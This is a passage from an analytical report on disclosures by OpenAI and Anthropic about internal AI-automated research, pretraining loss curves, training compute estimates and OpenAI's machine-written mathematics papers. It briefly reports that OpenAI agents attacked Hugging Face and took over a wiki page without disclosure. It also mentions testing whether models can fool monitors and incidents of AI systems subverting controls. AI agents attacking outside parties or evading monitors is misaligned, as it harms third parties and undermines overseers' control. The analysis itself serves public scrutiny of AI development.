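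Anthropic has met this limit in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. By October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) had found the same problem outside engineering. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Staff responded by building tools to keep track of agents, which is useful but adds more work that isn't research.

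Running time has similar problems. Wilmers and colleagues reported that interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, but Anthropic has also said that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. If the six hours include waiting, they contain only about 1.2 hours of work. Anthropic's ratio also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 3.1 for the same month, because Anthropic's covers interactive agents across the whole company, while OpenAI's covers a research organization and includes subagents.

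Growing computing power is another reason for caution. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Redwood's model of progress in methods but lets computing power for experiments grow as well:

Progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If computing power doubles and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. The number of experiments per person could also double without any help from AI, so OpenAI's record number of experiments is weak evidence that agents caused the increase. Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to METR's guess that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, and argues that the share falls below half after allowing for growth in computing power. The share depends partly on what counts as AI's effect, because a company has good reason to buy more computing power when AI makes its researchers more productive.

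### What the companies have to gain

Each company chose what to measure and when to publish. The same numbers can also serve opposite purposes. Heavy use of agents in research makes a company look advanced to customers and investors, and publishing data on the dangers of that use makes it look careful.

OpenAI has used its figures in both ways. When the September post came out, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and evidence had just emerged that another group of agents had taken over a German wiki page, a takeover that OpenAI had failed to disclose (Fortune, 2026). In the post, OpenAI described pausing some of its training and tightening its controls. But it later repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about how more capable models let customers spend more and take on more work.

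Anthropic published its measures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. A rapid rise in AI-led research supports the case for a slowdown, and it also helps a company that is about to sell shares, as Anthropic was that fall. Both incentives favor a high figure, which is a reason to check where the company could have counted too generously, such as at the line between AL3 and AL4.

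Unflattering figures are more credible because a company has little to gain from publishing them. OpenAI reported that agents fail at three-quarters of complex inference coding tasks, and critics soon used its data to argue that forecasts were too optimistic. Anthropic's oversight figures are also unflattering, since they show how little of its agents' work people see. Naam considers OpenAI's disclosures more detailed than Anthropic's and calls Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment irresponsible.

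Outsiders can check a few claims. Epoch AI studied the public code repository for Codex and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that was estimated to take more than 24 hours. This supports OpenAI's claim that its staff write code faster, though the support is limited because the estimates come from AI models. Codex is also a product that engineers maintain, so the study can't show whether OpenAI's researchers are finding better methods.

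### The value of repeating the measurements

A biased measure can still show a trend if the bias stays constant. If OpenAI's agent-workdays overstated useful work by a factor of three in both August and November, useful work by agents per human workday still grew by 84%, because the error cancels when the later figure is divided by the earlier one. Publishing on a regular schedule also stops a company from publishing only in good months or choosing a convenient week.

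The error cancels only if the definition and the way people work stay the same. If researchers start using many more subagents, running time can rise without more useful work getting done. OpenAI acknowledges that its tools are changing quickly and that its metrics cover most but not all agent use. It also plans to improve its methods, which could make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones, as happened to the Foundation Model Transparency Index when its questions changed. OpenAI could avoid this by publishing each revised measure alongside the old one for a few months, or by recalculating the earlier figures.

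With a longer series of measurements, readers could also find out which inputs predict results. Agent time would be a poor guide to progress if it doubled several times while capability scores kept rising at the same rate, but it could serve as an early warning if scores began to rise faster a few months after each increase. OpenAI and Anthropic have published too few figures so far for readers to tell which case holds.

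### What outsiders want companies to disclose

Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosures about internally deployed models in four areas: capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. OpenAI's figures on the kinds of work agents do and how often people intervene are close to the recommended disclosures on use. Anthropic's oversight figures cover part of those on safety. But Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose whether they have tested their models' ability to fool the monitors, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

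Charnock and colleagues' most useful proposal for judging a company's internal frontier is for the company to report how much of its internal AI use involves internally deployed models, how those models are related to public ones, and how they score on a few public benchmarks. They suggest updating the scores after each major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would be more informative if readers knew how many came from models that outsiders couldn't use. Companies could give the most sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties.

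*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post about metrics proposed in March 2026, looks beyond the speed of research. It addresses whether safety research and defenses would keep up if AI made research much faster, and whether people would still understand what was happening. The metrics include how much of a company's research spending goes on capital, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. OpenAI moved towards the first two in November, when it compared agent use with labor costs and reported where researchers spend their time.

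Pistillo and colleagues focus on review and decision-making because they think companies are already close to handing all the routine execution of research to AI. They read too much into Anthropic's 26% when they take it to mean that AI increasingly makes high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. An agent can lead a task without having any influence over deployment, and they also write in the same report that people still make the consequential decisions. But their main complaint is fair. Companies disclose this information voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own metrics, so policymakers can't compare one company with another.

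They want a US standards center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would quickly write a minimum reporting standard. OpenAI has also said that the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Epoch AI's classification and automation scale, which OpenAI and Anthropic have each used in part, would be a practical starting point. Under Pistillo and colleagues' proposal, companies could report directly to the government, through published safety reports, or both. If reports went only to the government, officials could compare companies, but other readers would still depend on what each company chose to publish.

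## Loss curves, training compute and the errors of outside estimates

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic each released a curve of pretraining loss, a measure that AI companies had long kept secret. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to reason at length or hold a conversation. Both curves ended with models that nobody outside the companies could use. Anthropic also disclosed roughly how much compute most of its recent models had needed, which showed that outside estimates had usually been too high.

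### What pretraining loss measures

To measure a model's pretraining loss, researchers use text that they kept out of the training data. At each position they look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of token xₜ given the tokens before it. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.25 (invented numbers), the negative logarithms would be 2.30, 0.92 and 1.39, and the loss would be their average, about 1.54.

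Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e raised to the power L. In this example it is about 4.6, which means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", which is the loss.

Developers had good reason to keep the figure secret, because it reflects the combined quality of their data, model design and training methods. A rival that sees a steady fall learns that an approach is still working, while one that sees a sudden fall may suspect a new method and look for it. OpenAI plotted loss in its GPT-4 report but hid the compute behind it. Pachocki (2026) finally published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledging that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

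### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki's November 22 post gave the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the best released model, had reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had reached 0.732. The geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

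Most of that improvement was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken almost seven years. The unreleased model, which METR left out of the fit, was ahead of Astra by about two months of progress at the new rate, or 16 months at the old one.

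Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that people should expect further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the new rate held, OpenAI would reach that range two or three months after its November model. But forecasting the loss is much easier than forecasting the abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

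Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes his remark, and Mowshowitz also collects doubts there about the curve itself. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that its shape was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small. Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer made longer tokens, each would be harder to predict, and GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were. That could explain part of the flat stretch before 2026, but not the steep fall afterwards unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

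Mowshowitz pointed out that the loss curve was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the main exception. During those years people argued about whether pretraining had stopped yielding gains. Raschka had kept saying that it had not, and he took the curve as support. The curve supports him clearly for 2026 but only partly for the years before. A company can use better methods to build a cheaper model with the same loss, so a flat curve doesn't show that its research had stalled. OpenAI had relevant figures throughout the debate but published them only after the curve had improved sharply.

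### Anthropic's curve

Twelve days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded "in kind". Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his article covers the company's models since Claude 1. It also gives many of their scores on AECI, the company's internal capability index. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values from his charts. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279 almost two years later. These are the most recent ones:

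| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss was the strongest one in use inside Anthropic. It scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, a larger lead than the 4.7-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A month earlier, readers had to trust METR's redacted assessment for much of what such models showed. Unlike OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, Kaplan's scores came out while the internal model was still ahead of the released one.

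Outsiders quickly began to infer methods from the curve. Opus 5.5 had a lower loss than Fable 5.1, although Opus models are smaller than Fable models. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size and cost of frontier models, took Opus 5.5's loss as a sign that Anthropic had found more efficient ways to pretrain, but guessed that Fable 5.2 was Fable 5 with more training. Neither guess is confirmed, but a competitor would want to draw these conclusions.

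### Why only the slopes are comparable

Anthropic's loss of 0.225 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.732, because each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is much more predictable than other code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, explains that readers can therefore compare only the slopes of the loss curves.

Comparing slopes between companies also needs care, because reported losses depend on the tokenizer. Suppose two companies test equally good models on the same text, and each model's negative logarithms add up to 250. One company's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, so they report losses of 1.00 and 1.25. If both models improve by 10%, the reported losses fall by 0.10 and 0.125, and the second company seems to be progressing faster. It is safer to compare each company's slope with its own earlier slope. OpenAI's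 became about seven times as steep in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its three unreleased models imply a fall of about 0.05 a year, roughly three times as fast. Three models over three months are weak evidence of a trend, but pretraining progress seems to have sped up at both companies in the same year.

Testing every frontier developer's models on the same dataset would remove much of the difficulty, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily assemble such a dataset (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

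Both companies published their curves as part of an argument about slowing down. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify informing competitors. Kaplan supported pacing but argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit, and he released data that showed its weaknesses. Neither company would have had this reason to disclose its loss a year earlier, and neither has promised to keep publishing it regularly.

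### What loss leaves out

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and doesn't change a model's pretraining loss. Kaplan's comparison shows how much a reader can miss by looking at loss alone:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
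| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but capability rose 10.5 points across them in eight months. It rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was 12 points less capable. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

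Anyone judging OpenAI's progress by its loss would therefore have missed most of it in 2024 and 2025 and overestimated it in 2026. According to 机器之心, METR found that capability scores in 2026 had not accelerated nearly as much as loss had. Outsiders know how well OpenAI's unreleased November model predicts OpenAI's code, but not how capable it is, because Anthropic had no index score for it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress doesn't show up in loss. He studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can measure their loss directly. Among models with the same loss, scores rose over time about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (the 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web pages and other text. About half of the progress among these models therefore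 came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models, and the table suggests that the share was much higher for OpenAI between 2023 and 2025.

Loss would also become less trustworthy if governments or companies adopted it as a limit. At present a low loss makes a company look good, so published figures may be too low. Under a limit, developers would benefit from a higher loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give some tokens a probability of zero. Kaplan described subtler methods, such as changing how training winds down or testing a model on unfamiliar formatting. He pointed out that these would do almost no commercial harm, since customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, whereas a company that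 made its model score worse on capability tests would usually have to sell a worse product.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted its losses against training compute. Without that plot, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than larger training runs. Outsiders have tried for years to estimate this missing information.

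One approach starts from the rule OpenAI used for GPT-3, six operations per parameter per token of training text. When a developer discloses neither number, outsiders often guess the size from the price. They estimate what it costs to run the model by assuming a profit margin and how efficiently the chips work, and then ask how large a model would cost that much. For the amount of text, they assume a certain number of tokens per parameter, k. With N parameters, the compute is:

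C = 6 × N × kN = 6kN²

Because N is squared, a mistake about model size has a large effect on the compute estimate. In most current models each token uses only some of the parameters, and N counts only those. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion such parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic's disclosure he lowered the guesses to 450 billion and 60, partly because he now thought the chips ran less efficiently than he had assumed. Together the two changes cut the estimate to 0.7 × 10²⁶, about a quarter of the original.

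Others start from the hardware. If a company uses 25,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time for 90 days, they perform about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations in total. The number of chips, the length of the run and the precision of the arithmetic are all uncertain. Older chips can do about twice as many operations a second at low precision, so assuming the wrong precision can double or halve the estimate.

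A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* guessed the size of Claude Mythos from the hardware it might run on. Assuming Anthropic would use Google's newest chips, which come in groups of 9,216 with 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, the commenter suggested about 10 trillion parameters in total, of which perhaps 0.8 to 1.2 trillion would be active for each token. Memory capacity is weak evidence for this, because at one byte per parameter such a model would fill less than 1% of a group's memory. At 60 to 120 training tokens per active parameter, the suggested sizes imply 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research speculated that Mythos took about 10²⁷, based on Anthropic's total compute.

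A company's total compute is easier to estimate than the compute used in a single training run, but it is a poor guide to the size of that run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and with the same chips as in the example above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments, generating training data and training other models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute each developer uses for research and for running its models, but these also give little indication of how large any one model's training run was.

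### What Anthropic corrected

Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who had answered METR's complaints about redactions, said the same on X and clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic had given outsiders some warning in early 2025, when it stated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though it added that future models would be much bigger.

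The correction is strong evidence against Nesov's original figure for the Opus 4 models, and he accepted it as such. It does not refute Greenblatt's guess about Mythos. "Most" refers to the number of models, and Anthropic releases small models as well as large ones, so the largest could have used ten times the stated amount and the sentence would still be true. Nesov noted that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more than 10²⁶. Kaplan's phrase about models that advanced the frontier shows that at least some leading models were below that threshold, but he did not name them.

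Anthropic also had a stake in the subject. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models they regulate, and since June Anthropic had been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵. Saying that leading models fall below the current threshold supports that proposal and makes the company look efficient. Still, this is a specific factual claim by two senior people who know the answer, and it fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

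### What an overestimate hides

If outsiders overestimate the compute behind a model, they underestimate the methods behind it. Researchers often combine the two as effective compute:

effective compute = operations used × efficiency of the methods

A model's performance indicates roughly how much effective compute went into it. If outsiders overestimate the number of operations used to train the model by a factor of four, they will underestimate the efficiency of its developer's methods by the same factor. The error for the Opus 4 models was about that large, according to Nesov's revised figures.

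This also distorts the apparent rate of progress if the error grows. If outsiders overestimated operations by a factor of four in both 2025 and 2026, they would still get the yearly improvement right. But suppose they were right in 2025 and four times too high in 2026, while effective compute grew 24-fold. If they thought operations had grown eightfold, they would conclude that methods had improved threefold. Operations would in fact have only doubled, so methods would have improved 12-fold. Anthropic published no series of past figures, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

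Many studies avoid the problem by leaving closed models out. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant conceded that the post's estimates exclude models without good compute figures, and expected this to make the estimates too low. The correction somewhat supports that expectation, because the excluded models include several of the most efficient ones.

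Forecasts depend on what caused the recent gains. Someone who attributes them to ever larger training runs should expect progress to slow when money, chips or electricity run short. Kaplan attributes the gains mainly to better methods, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding those methods takes many experiments. A shortage of chips could still slow progress, but outsiders would see little warning of it in the size of the largest training run.

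Monitoring large chip clusters would also reveal less than people had hoped. backslashN's Shortform warns that this may be really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a group with a modest, unmonitored cluster might train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods found since are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

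## Mathematics papers written by unreleased OpenAI models

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They gave readers unusually direct evidence of what the company's most advanced internal models could do, because outsiders can check a proof without knowing anything about its author. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are harder to use as evidence, since only the companies can run the models behind them and outsiders can't check the results.

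### The October release

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. A month earlier, the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts OpenAI's claims at full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider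 normal for frontier mathematics.

Many of the papers come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, OpenAI counted 300 main results in Lean for the 719 remaining manuscripts, or about 42%. OpenAI promised to add more, and in November the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, put the share at about 45%.

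### Why a checked proof sets a minimum

Lean checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't follow, regardless of OpenAI's reputation or enthusiasm for its own model. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper on a benchmark of open problems, states that "an accepted proof is a proof". Each accepted proof therefore sets a minimum on what OpenAI's best system can do.

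A company that hides thousands of its model's failures makes the model look more reliable than it is, but the model still found the proofs that the company published. Selective publication distorts many other kinds of evidence more seriously, because luck can produce a good result. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, and anyone who hears only about that person will mistake luck for skill. A long proof leaves almost no room for luck, because every step has to be valid.

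It is hard to believe that people wrote the proofs, because the results cover 372 problems across most areas of mathematics and appeared less than six weeks after OpenAI began training the model. The suspicion would be reasonable for a single result, since OpenAI employs mathematicians.

Errors are more likely in the formal statement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes this statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0, so a careless translation could turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the statements is usually much less work than checking the proofs.

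A correct proof may also have been published before. In 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* explains that the model had found existing papers with the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, said that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The episode showed that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature, which implies a much lower minimum level of ability than solving the problems would have. The same mistake is less likely for the most famous problems in the October release, because mathematicians would have noticed an earlier solution.

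The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to interpret as a measure of the model alone. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company began the effort after hearing rumors that two problems of this rank had been solved. OpenAI later connected the rumors with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used its tools in their own work on related equations. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before it was public. The company thought de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but could not rule this out.

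People also steered the search. OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes after one group solved a similar problem without viscosity. It then passed the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. The proof is valid however it was found, but it shows at least what the people and agents could achieve together. Most of the October papers needed one agent and one prompt, so they are better evidence of what the model can do by itself.

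Readers of papers without a Lean version depend on human checking, which is slower and less certain. Constantin reports that a mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that all the results had been properly checked. OpenAI has misjudged proofs before. In February it ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct but had changed its mind about another it first thought was right.

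The lack of a Lean version is not itself a sign of error. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes formalizing a breakthrough as almost a separate project, and a model that can make a breakthrough may not be able to formalize it.

### What the number of attempts adds

If OpenAI had reported only its 372 successes, nobody could have worked out a success rate. The model might have succeeded on 93% of 400 problems or on less than 1% of 40,000. With the total of about 4,000, readers can calculate the rate for several definitions of success:

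| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A solution or progress, with a Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

The last row assumes that the 42% for manuscripts also holds for problems.

A 9% success rate is more useful in mathematics than it sounds, because OpenAI can easily discard the failures when Lean can check the answers. If people have to check them instead, they face about ten failures for every success, unless the model flags its failed attempts.

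Readers would also need to know how many tries the model had at each problem. If one try succeeds with probability q, the probability that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts would solve about 9.6% of problems if it had ten attempts at each, which is close to OpenAI's rate. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, which suggests that it didn't make repeated attempts. But a company could send the same prompt many times and describe only the run that succeeded.

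OpenAI had been less open about failures in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reported results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%.

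Even if the rumor is true, the rise from 2% to 9% doesn't show that the newer model was more than four times as good. OpenAI may have chosen harder problems in August, or set a higher standard for what to announce. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% rate from another OpenAI announcement before October, and comparing with that rate would suggest that the model had become much worse. A success rate depends on the problems as much as on the model, so a fair comparison would test both models on the same problems.

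First Proof came closer to this, because outsiders chose the ten problems and OpenAI tried them all. FrontierMath Erdős goes further, with a public list of 68 open problems and a standard budget of $300 for each. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. If OpenAI ran its unreleased models on this list and published every result, readers could compare those models directly with released ones.

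In September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group has nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead. OpenAI gave the number of problems and an average cost, but according to Leech and colleagues it published the prompts for only ten proofs.

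The group also asked companies to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models, which it feared would create a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI defended such tests as a way to develop better tools for scientists. If companies stopped the tests, mathematicians would compete on fairer terms, but outsiders would lose some of their best evidence of what private models can do.

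### How far ahead the unreleased models were

The minimum capability shown by these papers rose quickly in 2026. After the First Proof attempts in February, OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved a conjecture on a question Erdős raised in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. The ten August results followed, then the Navier–Stokes work and the October papers.

The dates of these results also indicate how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones. OpenAI published the August results on the first of the month. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) covered the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The internal version therefore existed at least a month before the release, and probably longer, since it had to find the proofs before OpenAI could prepare the papers.

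OpenAI began training a new model on August 28, and that model's agents solved Navier–Stokes on September 5. On September 8, OpenAI described the model, still unreleased, as "significantly more capable" than Astra, which it had released less than a week earlier.

The new model was still unreleased on October 6, a month after the Navier–Stokes proof, so its lead over released models was at least that long. Pretraining loss gives a rough upper limit on the lead. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model released by November 22, had almost exactly the loss at which Pachocki said groundbreaking mathematics began. If Astra is as good at mathematics as the new model, released models caught up within about eleven weeks. But models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, so the lead may have been longer.

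The October papers also appeared after a delay. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated September 18, and OpenAI posted it 18 days later. On September 21, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems and that the pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians. The larger total two weeks later doesn't measure how much the model had improved, because it includes partial results and OpenAI may have worked through more of its list.

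An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4, the technology site GeekRadar reported. The conjecture held that any space continuously equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it, and the papers construct counterexamples. The main result has a Lean proof, so it sets another lower bound on what OpenAI's internal models can do. It doesn't yet show how many months ahead of public models they are, because that requires a public model that can do the same. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the problem now would not be fair if the model could look up the answer.

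### What the papers don't reveal

Mathematicians can learn new methods from the proofs, but rival AI companies learn very little about how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Rivals do learn that such results are possible, and that can be enough to start a race, as when a rumor led OpenAI to work on Navier–Stokes.

Readers also know the costs only roughly. OpenAI said the average October result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem the model succeeded on. The August estimate of about $2,000 for ten results also seems to leave out failures.

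The work on Navier–Stokes cost far more. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems in that effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million, went to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's cost of running the unreleased model may be quite different, and these figures exclude the cost of training it.

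OpenAI said training began on August 28, but the model's age is uncertain. A large model usually takes weeks or months to train, yet this one solved Navier–Stokes after eight days. OpenAI may have started from a model it had already pretrained, in which case the work began before August 28, though it is unclear how long before.

It is also unclear whether skill at proofs carries over to AI research. Developers can automatically reward a model for proofs that Lean accepts, so they can expect faster improvement in mathematics than in work without such a check. Testing an idea for a better model takes experiments and scarce computing power, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Some AI research is closer to mathematics, such as speeding up a program, where the result is easy to measure. But developers have no comparable test for deciding which experiment should get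 a week of computing power.

OpenAI's November measurements of AI-assisted research support this caution. Its agents were still failing most tasks of one complex kind after an OpenAI model had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Some of those agents may have used weaker models, so the kind of work may not explain the whole difference.
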